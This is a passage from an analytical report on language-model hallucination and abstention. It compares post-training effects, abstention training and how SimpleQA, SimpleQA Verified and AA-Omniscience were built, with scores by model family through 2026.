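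To reduce guessing, a model or a program that monitors it needs some sign of when an answer is likely to be wrong. One such sign is how much the model's answers vary when it gets the same question several times. Huang and colleagues scored how well this variation separates right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.78 before post-training and 0.51 after it. These results don't measure how often models chose to guess, because the prompts asked for a name and did not mention abstaining.

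After post-training, confident errors were about twice as common on PopQA, which has many obscure subjects, as on TriviaQA. They accounted for 9.4% of Mistral-7B's answers on PopQA and 4.6% on TriviaQA, and for 4.1% and 1.7% of Llama 3.1 8B's. Much of this difference arises because models get more PopQA questions wrong, but rarity also seems to make a wrong answer somewhat more likely to be confident. Among wrong answers alone, the confident share was 15% on PopQA and 11% on TriviaQA for Mistral-7B, and 7% and 4% for Llama. Within PopQA, confident errors were most common for subjects with between 10 and 10,000 monthly page views.

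The researchers also followed one Llama 3.1 model through each stage of Tülu 3, a post-training recipe whose data and intermediate models are public. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Stage completed | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| Fine-tuning on example replies | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
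| Training on which of two replies is preferred | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable answers | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

Confident errors rose nearly 14-fold from the first row to the last. Confident answers became about four times as common, and the share that were wrong roughly tripled. The model's confidence rose more than its accuracy justified. The last stage, which resembles the training that produces reasoning models, added fewer confident errors than the stage before it.

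Huang and colleagues conclude that post-training increases confident errors mostly by changing the model's weights, and much less through chat formatting. Their results support this only for Mistral-7B, which made 1,630 confident errors with chat formatting and 864 without it, compared with 63 for the version without post-training. For Llama 3 8B, removing the formatting reduced confident errors from 637 to 108, so formatting accounted for most of the increase.

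The size of the effect is also uncertain because two tables contradict each other on how post-training changed Mistral-7B's accuracy. One shows overall accuracy falling from 52.3% to 41.6%. The other shows it rising from 28.5% to 38.2% on PopQA and from 45.1% to 59.6% on TriviaQA. Confident errors increased at least tenfold in both tables, so the direction of the effect is more believable than any single figure.

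### Teaching a model to decline

Developers can train a model to say "I don't know" using reinforcement learning that penalizes errors. The model answers each question many times. A correct answer scores one point, a wrong answer scores below zero, and "I don't know" scores zero, so training favors "I don't know" where the model's answers are wrong too often. Another method is to ask the model each training question several times and use "I don't know" as the target reply for those it keeps getting wrong.

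Either method can make a model decline questions that it would have answered correctly. *Beyond Math and Code* measured the resulting loss of accuracy for KnowRL, a 2025 method that teaches a model to recognize when it does not know an answer and abstain. KnowRL lowered all four models' average accuracy on five factual tests, by 1.9 to 7.8 points. On PopQA, accuracy fell by 2.8 to 6.4 points. Training one model for longer produced more refusals but no more correct answers. The comparison counted only correct answers, so it does not show how many errors abstaining prevented.

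By contrast, *Beyond Math and Code* proposes a method whose reward for the final answer penalizes refusals and wrong answers equally, which is the incentive that Kalai and colleagues warn about. The method raised accuracy in all 30 combinations of model and test, but some of that gain, including on PopQA, may come from models guessing where they used to decline.

Prompting a model to be cautious can work badly. When Huang and colleagues told Llama 3 8B to reply "I do not know" unless it was completely confident, its confident errors fell by only 5.6%, and it kept just 65.2% of its correct answers. They had more success limiting how strongly training can make the model favor one reply over another. After eight passes through the training data, Mistral-7B made 1,559 confident errors with the limit and 2,409 without it, and the limit raised its accuracy by 3.8 points. After a single pass, the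 difference in confident errors was only 2.4%, so the limit mainly prevents the damage from training too long.

Some finished models are good at declining to answer questions about subjects that don't exist. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 invented species of microbe and allowed "NA" as an answer. The share of false answers ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, to 92% for Llama 3.2 3B. GPT-5 gave false answers 2.5% of the time, so a larger model doesn't always give fewer false answers. But a model that answered "NA" to everything would have had a perfect score. Real obscure subjects are harder, because a model may recall some facts about them and not others.

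Kalai and colleagues measured both the cost and the benefit of abstaining on real questions. They had each of their four models answer every SimpleQA question twice. The same model then compared the two answers, and declined if they were inconsistent. The percentages of wrong answers below follow from the published accuracies and net scores:

| Model | Correct, one answer | Wrong, one answer | Correct, with check | Wrong, with check |
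|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

The check removed roughly two to four wrong answers for every correct one. It raised every model's net score but lowered every model's accuracy, so a company that judged the check by accuracy alone would reject it.

GPT-5-mini's trained tendency to decline questions had a better tradeoff. Compared with guessing on almost everything, its normal behavior avoided nearly ten wrong answers for each correct one it withheld. This is partly because guesses about obscure facts are usually wrong, so declining to answer loses few correct answers. But the model could answer only 21.8% of the questions correctly, and declining lost 5.8 percentage points, more than a quarter of that total. A plain accuracy score would count all of those lost answers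 as facts the model could not recall.

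## Scores on SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified since 2024

SimpleQA became a standard test of how well models recall facts without search soon after OpenAI released it in late 2024. On SimpleQA Verified, Google's cleaned-up version, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 55% without search in 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 72% later that year. These raw scores are a poor measure of how much models' recall of rare facts has improved, because OpenAI and Google both favored questions that particular models had failed, and because models differ widely in how readily they guess. GPT-5-mini, for example, declined many SimpleQA questions.

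### How OpenAI chose the questions

The SimpleQA questions were written by people OpenAI calls AI trainers. Each question needed a single answer that would not change over time, and a web page to support it. The trainer then read answers from four OpenAI models and could keep the question only if at least one was wrong, so a question could pass even if the other three were right. For most of the work all four models were versions of GPT-4, but towards the end OpenAI replaced one with the weaker GPT-3.5 to let in some easier questions.

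A second trainer answered each question without seeing the first trainer's answer. OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers matched and the sources came from at least two websites, which left 4,326 questions. To check the answer key, Wei and colleagues gave 1,000 of these to a third trainer, whose answers differed from the key on 56. They traced 15 of the mismatches to the automatic grader and 13 to the third trainer's own mistakes. The other 28 came from faults in the test, so they estimated its error rate at about 3%. In one case, two reputable websites gave different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve.

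### How rare the facts are

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many of these questions concern thinly documented subjects, but their sources give a rough idea. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions, or 81%. Fandom, which hosts encyclopedias written by fans, came second with 410. The rule about two websites also excludes the rarest facts, those that only one site states.

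Many of the questions ask for an obscure detail about a well-documented subject. One asks for the longitude of Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, and another asks how long a character in the television show *Severance* worked in a certain department. Other questions are about obscure subjects. One asks how many games Matija Radović played for the Hofstra Pride, a college basketball team, in the 2017–18 season. The original test also has 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, which closely resemble the town-founding questions in Li's harder tiers. SimpleQA mostly covers the better-documented part of the long tail, where a model has probably had some chance to learn the answer.

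### How Google cut the test to 1,000 questions

Haas and colleagues removed more than three-quarters of SimpleQA's questions in several steps and measured how each step changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score. The F-score averages a model's accuracy on all questions and its accuracy on the questions it attempted.

| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
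| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Remove near-duplicates | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions whose source sites restrict AI crawlers | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Remove questions with conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Accept a range for numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Remove questions that all the leading models answered correctly | 1,000 | 55.6 |

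Haas and colleagues dropped 809 questions that relied on websites that tell AI companies not to use their pages for training, partly because the answer to a niche question may appear on very few websites. The remaining questions are therefore more likely to cover facts that AI companies were free to train on, which probably makes the test less representative of rarely documented facts.

The search for conflicting sources removed 145 of 1,218 questions, or 12%, which is four times the error rate that Wei and colleagues had estimated. The two figures can be reconciled because Haas and colleagues, at several earlier steps, had preferred to keep questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all got wrong. Good models are reliably marked wrong on a question whose answer key is incorrect, so selecting for hard questions also selects for questions with errors in the key.

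Haas and colleagues also loosened the grading of numbers. Asked how many UN Volunteers served in 2019, a model answered 8,333, and the original grader marked it wrong because the answer key listed 8,282. The new key accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. Small counts must still match exactly. Together, the repairs to the key raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score by 4.4 points. They then removed 73 easy questions to leave room for future models to improve, which lowered the score by 2.8 points.

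### Scores without search, from GPT-4o to Gemini 3 Pro

The table below gives accuracy without search. The most recent figures come from Google DeepMind, which compared Gemini 3 Pro with its predecessor and two competitors.

| Model | Released | Test | Correct (%) | Declined (%) | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | SimpleQA | 38.2 | 1.0 | Wei and colleagues |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | SimpleQA | 42.7 | 9.2 | Wei and colleagues |
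| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Verified | 34.4 | 3.0 | Haas and colleagues |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | Verified | 39.8 | 0.7 | Haas and colleagues |
| o3 | April 2025 | Verified | 51.6 | 0.7 | Haas and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Verified | 19.2 | 64.5 | Haas and colleagues |
| DeepSeek R1 (0528) | May 2025 | Verified | 32.7 | 3.6 | Haas and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | Verified | 55.3 | 1.1 | Haas and colleagues |
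| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Verified | 50.9 | 5.4 | Haas and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | Verified | 54.5 | – | Google DeepMind |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Verified | 29.3 | – | Google DeepMind |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | Verified | 34.9 | – | Google DeepMind |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Verified | 72.1 | – | Google DeepMind |

The series has fewer scores after that. One 2026 collection of scores lists a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, released that February, at 77.3%. No SimpleQA score from the laboratories or the research group Epoch AI was found for GPT-6, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 4 or the best open-weight models of 2026. The only open-weight model in the table, DeepSeek R1, is from May 2025.

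Newer reports also use different measures. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web version of part of Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, uses net score as the main measure for its factual tests, including SimpleQA Verified. Net scores can't be compared directly with plain accuracy scores. On factual questions without search, for example, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct answers, but it also gave more wrong answers and had a slightly lower net score.

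The table also contains some large drops. GPT-5.1 scored 16 points below GPT-5, perhaps because it declined to answer more questions, or because Google ran it with different settings than Haas and colleagues used for GPT-5. Settings can change scores substantially. Epoch AI measured Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 55% on the science test GPQA Diamond, while Anthropic had reported 65%. Epoch AI also noted that testers often do not publish their prompts.

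### Epoch AI's instruction to guess

Epoch AI runs SimpleQA Verified itself and reports plain accuracy. In August 2026 it reported that, when given the questions with no further instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the 1,000 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Haiku 4.5 could therefore score no more than 18% on that version of the test, however many of the answers it had stored.

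Epoch AI worked with the firm Generality Labs to test nine instructions on 12 models, and chose one that begins "This is a guessing game, not a test" and tells the model that wrong answers carry no penalty. The models that Epoch AI retested with this instruction declined under 1% of questions on average, down from 15%. Epoch AI then retired all the scores it had measured without the instruction, because they would not be comparable with the new ones.

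This is a clear improvement for measuring recall. A model that would have declined a question it could answer now has to try, as GPT-5-mini did when Kalai and colleagues told it always to guess. But the new scores include some lucky guesses. About a fifth of the questions have a number as the answer, and many of those are small counts, which are much easier to guess than a full date. The new scores also don't measure how often a model would guess when not told to.

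The laboratories used no such common instruction for their figures, which puts the Claude models at the greatest disadvantage. Claude Opus 4 was right on 54% of the questions it attempted, about the same as GPT-5, but its accuracy was 19% because it declined nearly two-thirds of the questions. Its F-score was 28. In a table that mixes F-scores with accuracy, Opus 4's score could therefore differ by nine points depending on the measure used, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's would hardly change.

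### Questions chosen because a model failed them

Selecting questions that one model got wrong lowers that model's score, and so makes other models look better by comparison. Suppose that an old and a new model each answer a share *a* of all possible questions correctly, and that both are right on a share *r*. If a tester keeps only the questions the old model failed, the old model scores zero, and the new one scores:

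(*a* − *r*) / (1 − *a*)

The new model scores 20% when *a* is 50% and *r* is 40%. It seems to have gained 20 points, although it can answer exactly as many questions as the old one. The effect is smaller when the two models recall nearly the same facts and disappears when they recall exactly the same facts.

OpenAI's filter was much looser than this, since the model that failed a question might well answer it correctly on a second attempt. Wei and colleagues still worried that the test might be hard only for OpenAI's models, so they also ran it on Anthropic's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 28.9%, below GPT-4o's 38.2%, which they took as a sign that the questions were hard for leading models in general. The lower score is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because Claude declined 35% of the questions and answered 44.5% of the rest correctly, compared with 38.0% for GPT-4o. Claude may have attempted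 mostly questions that were easier for it, but GPT-4o's higher overall score came at least partly from answering nearly everything.

Google's second round of selection allows a better estimate, because Haas and colleagues ran the same 13 models on both versions of the test. GPT-4o, one of the three models they used as filters, had an F-score 3.5 points lower on the new version. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, successors to another filter model, scored 4.0 and 4.4 points lower. The other ten models gained a little under one point on average. Being related to a filter model can't fully explain the drops, since Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose predecessor was the third filter, lost only 1.4 points.

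GPT-5's F-score was 12.1 points above GPT-4o's on the original SimpleQA and 17.4 points above it on SimpleQA Verified. Nearly a third of the larger gap therefore comes from changes to the test, mostly the selection of questions that GPT-4o failed but perhaps also the corrected answers. The 12.1-point gap is probably also larger than the real improvement, because OpenAI chose the original questions to be hard for models closely related to GPT-4o.

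But this kind of inflation happens only once. It raises every later model's score relative to the models used as filters, so two newer models that weren't used as filters benefit about equally.

### Leaked answers and hidden searches

SimpleQA's questions and answers have been public since 2024, so newer models may have seen them in training, unlike GPT-4o, which came out before the test. Epoch AI suspects this contamination in Qwen3-Max-Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In the 2026 collection that lists Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3 Max scores 67.5%, twice the score of DeepSeek R1 and well above GPT-5. The suspicion is unconfirmed, but it is a good reason to leave Qwen3 Max out of any trend.

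A score can also be high because the model looked the answers up. Haas and colleagues report nearly perfect results on SimpleQA Verified when models have tools such as search. Wizwand, a website that collects results, lists top accuracies of 95.3% on SimpleQA and 82.5% on SimpleQA Verified. The model that scored 95.3% almost certainly had search, because that score is far above what any model in the table achieved from its weights alone and close to the highest possible, given that about 3% of the original answer key is in doubt. It is harder to tell whether the model that scored 82.5% had search, since it is only five points above Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither score belongs in a series on parametric recall unless the original report confirms that search was off.

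The choice of grader can also affect scores. Wei and colleagues checked 300 answers graded by a ChatGPT model and disagreed with only two of the grades. But in Inspect Evals' *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified*, a free program for running both tests, the model under test grades its own answers unless the user names another grader, so a weak model might accept its own mistakes.

### How much of the rise is real

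The 17.6-point gain from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro is the clearest evidence of better recall. Gemini 2.5 Pro declined only about 1% of the questions, so guessing more often could have added very little to its score. Gemini 3 Pro declined about 1% of the original SimpleQA when Kalai and colleagues tested it. Neither model was used to filter the questions, both were scored with the same answer key, and Google lists the result under parametric knowledge. Almost all of the gain therefore seems to come from better recall, unless Gemini 3 Pro had learned the answers from the test itself.

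Leaked answers probably don't explain most of the improvement. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) gives January 2025 as the end of the model's knowledge, a few months after SimpleQA became public, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's knowledge ends in the same month. Google could have added newer material in post-training, so the matching dates don't rule out a leak. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) provides stronger evidence. It reports that Gemini 3 Pro made 35% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on a separate set of factual questions, half of them private. Its errors on SimpleQA Verified fell by a similar 39%. Anthropic's models also improved on private questions, from 41% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 60.1% for Mythos Preview on a difficult internal set, though a change in how often the models declined to answer may account for some of that gain.

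OpenAI's gains look smaller after correction. GPT-4.1 was not a filter model and answered almost every question, so GPT-5's 11-point gain over it is more trustworthy than the comparison with GPT-4o. But o3, released in the same month as GPT-4.1, scored slightly higher than GPT-5. Unlike GPT-4.1, both o3 and GPT-5 reason before answering. This helps models recall facts they have already stored, so the gain may come more from better recall than from a larger store of facts.

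The cause of Google's gain is less clear, because both Gemini models think. Calderon and colleagues found that the two had stored nearly the same share of facts from the openings of Wikipedia articles, and that Gemini 3 Pro recalled about 8 percentage points more of them when it could think. The gain on SimpleQA Verified was more than twice as large. Perhaps Gemini 3 Pro had also stored more details from deeper in those articles or from other websites. It may also be a larger model, which would fit Li's flat trend among models of a fixed size, but Google has not published the size of either Gemini.

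Even a real gain on SimpleQA may not extend to other rarely documented facts. Wikipedia is a source for four-fifths of the original questions, so a company could raise its score by repeating Wikipedia more often in its model's training data. The model would then recall more facts from Wikipedia, but not facts missing from it, such as the birthplace of a painter who has no article. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) can't rule this out, because its questions on parametric recall all have answers in Wikipedia. Researchers could check by separately scoring old and new models on the 800 or so SimpleQA questions without a Wikipedia source. If the newer models had gained just as much on those, it would be much better evidence that they had improved on rare facts in general.

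## Accuracy and guessing on AA-Omniscience by model family

AA-Omniscience draws on professional sources, while SimpleQA draws mostly on Wikipedia. Artificial Analysis has kept running AA-Omniscience on new models since its launch in November 2025. The firm publishes accuracy and the hallucination rate (wrong answers as a share of all questions not answered correctly), which together help show whether a company's newer models recall more facts or guess less than its older ones.

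### How a GPT-5 agent wrote the questions

The first version of the test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues built an agent, running on GPT-5, that wrote the questions from official documentation and other authoritative publications. They tried the questions on models from many companies to make sure the final set was hard enough.

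The agent also rewrote or discarded questions that were ambiguous or depended on a particular source. For example, it changed "What error is thrown in the example of super.prop?" to ask which JavaScript error results from using the delete operator on super.prop, and it dropped a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the answers to the first version of AA-Omniscience. It accepted quantities that were correct to the last significant figure, but version numbers had to match exactly, so "1.5" was wrong if the correct answer was "1.5.0".

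Jackson and colleagues published 600 of the questions and kept the rest private, so leaked answers are less of a concern than with SimpleQA. However, GPT-5's wording of the questions may favor OpenAI's models, and filtering for difficulty may have made models from autumn 2025 look worse relative to later ones, as OpenAI's filter did to GPT-4o on SimpleQA.

### Specialist facts and obscure subjects

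A PopQA question is hard when few people look up its subject. Many AA-Omniscience questions are about well-known subjects but ask for details that few people need. One asks which version of NumPy, a widely used Python library, first let users pass an empty list to a certain function. Another asks which county contained the 79-acre farm in *Loveless v. Diehl*, a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court decision. The farm's location is probably a rare fact by any measure, but many websites have copies of NumPy's documentation.

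Some of the questions also test understanding. A model that knows anatomy well might work out how many arteries cross the rim of a man's pelvis without having read the number, but it could not work out the year Eliot, Maine, was founded.

Jackson and colleagues did not attach a popularity proxy to the questions, so nobody can split the scores by rarity. The questions are all in English, and many of the sources come from the United States and Britain. A higher score is therefore good evidence that a model knows more expert detail, but only indirect evidence that it recalls rarely documented facts. Fewer than 2% of the questions first became answerable in 2025, so recency has a limited effect on the scores.

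### The first results

Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 were the only models of the 36 in the original paper with a net score above zero, meaning they gave more right answers than wrong ones. Opus 4.1 scored highest, with just 4.8. It answered 36% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 48%. Per 100 questions, GPT-5 at high effort (a setting for how much a model thinks) gave three more right answers than Opus 4.1 and about 18 more wrong ones.

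Claude Haiku 4.5 had one of the lowest hallucination rates, 26%, but its accuracy was only 16%, so it gave more wrong answers than right ones and had a net score of about −6. The best model varied by field, with Opus 4.1 leading in law, software and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science. Larger open-weight models were generally more accurate but did not reliably guess less. Jackson and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 405B beat the larger Kimi K2 models on net score because it guessed less.

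Differences of two or three points between releases mean little, because the published figures for a single model have changed by about that much. GPT-5's accuracy at high effort, for example, rose from 39% in November 2025 to 41% in March 2026. Chance is unlikely to explain the change, since scores barely varied when Jackson and colleagues ran the test ten times on a sample of models. Changes to the questions, the grading or the model's settings are more plausible causes.

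### OpenAI: more right answers, and a late fall in guessing

The figures below are percentages on version 1 of the test, except for the net score. Most come from the data that Jackson and colleagues had published by March 2026. The shares of wrong answers and most of the net scores are calculated from the other columns.

| Model | Effort | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
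| GPT-4o (November 2024) | No thinking | 20 | 30 | 38 | −11 |
| GPT-4.1 | No thinking | 24 | 60 | 80 | −36 |
| o3 | Default | 38 | 54 | 87 | −15 |
| GPT-5 | High | 41 | 49 | 82 | −8 |
| GPT-5.1 | High | 38 | 32 | 51 | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | Extra high | 44 | 45 | 80 | −1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Extra high | 52 | 42 | 87 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Extra high | 57 | 37 | 86 | 20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Max | ≤ 58 | ≥ 38 | 92 | ≤ 20 |
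| GPT-6 Astra | Max | ≤ 62 | ≥ 19 | 51 | ≤ 43 |

Accuracy nearly tripled between GPT-4o and GPT-5.5, but there was no similar improvement in the hallucination rate. Except for GPT-5.1, every model in the table between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol had a hallucination rate above 79%.

GPT-6 Astra broke the pattern in September 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the hallucination rate at max effort fell from 92% for Sol to 51% for Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. The limits in the last two rows follow from a formula that links the three measures, with each written as a fraction:

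net score = accuracy − hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

Rearranged, it gives accuracy:

accuracy = (net score + hallucination rate) / (1 + hallucination rate)

Astra scored 44 at high effort and 43 at extra-high effort on the September leaderboard for Jackson and colleagues' test, and no other Astra setting scored higher. Its accuracy at max effort was therefore at most about (0.43 + 0.51) / 1.51, or 62%, and Sol's was at most 58%. Per 100 questions, Astra gave about 19 fewer wrong answers and 4 more right ones than Sol, so most of its improvement came from guessing less.

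Scores also depend on how much reasoning effort a model is set to use. GPT-5.2 answered 38% of questions correctly and 38% incorrectly at medium effort, compared with 44% and 45% at extra-high effort, so wrong answers rose slightly more than right ones. Part of the increase in hallucination rate from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 may therefore come from the difference in settings, since GPT-5.1 was run at high effort and GPT-5.2 at extra-high.

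OpenAI's hallucination rate for Astra is far lower than its AA-Omniscience rate and evidently measures something else. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), the launch post first gave 4.2%, and a copy saved about three hours later gave 2%. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol changed from 12.2% to 9.4%. Astra improves on Sol in both companies' numbers, but comparing OpenAI's 2% with another model's AA-Omniscience rate would be very misleading.

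### Anthropic: more guessing but fewer wrong answers

Anthropic's models began as the cautious ones. These are again version 1 figures, with the Opus 4.1 row from November 2025:

| Model | Effort | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Thinking | 28 | 28 | 39 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Thinking | 36 | 31 | 48 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Thinking | 46 | 32 | 60 | 13 |
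| Claude Opus 4.6 | Max | 46 | 33 | 61 | 14 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Max | 65 | 22 | 64 | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Max | 67 | 24 | 73 | 43 |

The share of all questions answered wrongly fell from 31% for Opus 4.1 to 24% for Fable 5.1, even though the hallucination rate rose from 48% to 73%. Fable 5.1 fails to answer correctly on only about half as many questions as Opus 4.1, but it guesses on a much larger share of them.

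The smaller upgrade from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 did not improve reliability. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions and set a new record for accuracy, but while its share of right answers rose by two percentage points, its share of wrong answers rose by about the same amount.

Jackson and colleagues' April 2026 leaderboard gave Opus 4.7 at max effort a net score of 26, nearly twice that of Opus 4.6. If its accuracy stayed at 46%, its hallucination rate was about 37%, close to the 36% implied for Opus 4.8. Both models also declined to answer unusually often on Li's Incompressible Knowledge Probes, so Anthropic probably made them more cautious. Opus 5 was less cautious: Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that its accuracy was 7 points higher than Opus 4.8's, but its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50%. Per 100 questions, that means seven more right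 answers and, for any plausible starting accuracy, three or four more wrong ones.

When Fable 5 launched in June, Artificial Analysis (2026) noted that Opus 4.8 had answered 9% of the questions as a fallback. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reported a net score of 40 and a hallucination rate of 55% at the time, which implies an accuracy of about 61%. By September the published figures were 65% and 64%. Fewer fallbacks to the more cautious Opus 4.8 would raise both numbers, but nobody has confirmed that explanation.

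### Google: first knowledge, then caution

| Model | Effort | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Default | 24 | 66 | 87 | −43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Default | 39 | 53 | 87 | −14 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | High | 56 | 40 | 91 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Default | 55 | 22 | 50 | 33 |

Gemini 3 Pro was the first model to score well above zero. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a net score of 13 at launch and accuracy 14 points above the previous best, Grok 4's. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* gives early figures of 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate. Both are slightly below those in the table, but either set of figures shows that the model almost never declined to answer.

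Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on AA-Omniscience was 17 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, about the same gain as on SimpleQA Verified. Because the two tests have very different questions and one is mostly private, similar gains on both are hard to explain by leaked answers or repeated training on Wikipedia.

Gemini 3.1 Pro improved on Gemini 3 Pro mainly by giving fewer wrong answers. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported a 38-point drop in the hallucination rate, and accuracy hardly changed. In the March data, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 39 fewer questions right out of 6,000 and about 1,070 fewer wrong, or about 27 fewer wrong answers for each right one lost. Either Gemini 3 Pro's extra guesses were almost never right, or Gemini 3.1 Pro also knew some new facts that made up for the lucky guesses it gave up.

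### DeepSeek and GLM

The two Chinese open-weight families in this table had improved in opposite ways by March 2026. The company Z AI makes the GLM models.

| Model | Effort | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 (December 2024) | No thinking | 25 | 67 | 89 | −41 |
| DeepSeek R1 (May 2025) | Thinking | 31 | 58 | 84 | −27 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Thinking | 33 | 54 | 82 | −21 |
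| GLM-4.6 | Thinking | 27 | 69 | 95 | −42 |
| GLM-4.7 | Thinking | 29 | 64 | 90 | −35 |
| GLM-5 | Thinking | 27 | 25 | 34 | 2 |

Z AI's GLM-5 got slightly fewer questions right than GLM-4.7, yet its net score was 37 points higher. The net score alone is therefore a misleading measure of how much more GLM-5 knows. DeepSeek's models gradually became more accurate but still attempted nearly every question.

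A model that recalls almost no facts can also have a very low hallucination rate. In September 2026, the very small model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on the leaderboard, at 1%.

### What version 1.1 changed

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm removed saturated questions, which had become too easy to help distinguish models, as well as the 600 it had published. It also added new questions, corrected faulty ones and switched to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna for grading. The firm warns that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

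Dropping easy questions can lower a model's accuracy and net score without changing its hallucination rate, which excludes questions answered correctly. Suppose a model gets 3,600 of 6,000 questions right and 1,200 wrong, and declines the rest. Its accuracy is 60%, its net score 40 and its hallucination rate 50%. Removing 1,000 questions that it always answers correctly lowers its accuracy to 52% and its net score to 28, but its hallucination rate stays at 50%. The hallucination rate is therefore safer to compare across versions, although the new questions and the new grader can still change it.

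Artificial Analysis says that most models score lower on version 1.1. Claude Fable 5.1 at max effort scored slightly higher, with accuracy rising from 67% to 68% and its net score from 43 to 46. Perhaps it gained more from the corrections to faulty questions than it lost from the removal of easy ones. The firm also compared public and private questions across 86 models and found almost identical net scores (a correlation of 0.991). This shows that the new public set is a fair sample, but it is weak evidence on whether questions have leaked into training data, since developers had hardly had time to train on the new set.

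The change makes OpenAI's latest result hard to interpret. Artificial Analysis reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra had a hallucination rate of 59% at max effort, compared with 51% for GPT-6 Astra on version 1. The newer model may well guess more, but Fable 5.1's rate fell from 73% to about 69% between versions of the test, so the change of test could account for some of the eight-point difference. A rate of 59% would mean 24 wrong answers per 100 questions at 60% accuracy, but 18 at 70%.

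Google's hallucination rate fell too far for such doubts to matter. At high effort, the rate was 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, compared with 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on version 1. Carbon's accuracy works out at about 59%. Argon's was at most about 48%, because its net score was outside the top three and so no higher than 46. Argon had the record low hallucination rate, but it left many more questions unanswered than Carbon did.

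### Claude Fable 5.1 against Gemini 4 Carbon

At the start of November 2026, Carbon led version 1.1 with a net score of 54, and Fable 5.1 led on accuracy. For Fable, the share of wrong answers is simply its accuracy minus its net score, 68 − 46, or 22%. For Carbon, the formula gives an accuracy of (0.54 + 0.11) / 1.11, or 58.6%, and the wrong answers are 11% of the remaining 41.4%. Per 100 questions:

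| Model | Effort | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Max | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% |

Excluding partly correct answers, about 93% of Carbon's answers and about 76% of Fable's were correct. Carbon is the better choice for someone who will act on an answer without checking it, such as a nurse asking about a dose. It also suits a system that can look up the questions the model declines to answer. Fable is better when answers are easy to check. For example, a lawyer trying to remember the name of a case gets nine more correct names per 100 questions from Fable than from Carbon, and can quickly identify the wrong ones by searching a legal database.

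How much a wrong answer costs decides which is better overall. If each wrong answer cancels *p* right ones, the two models tie when:

68 − 22*p* = 58.6 − 4.6*p*

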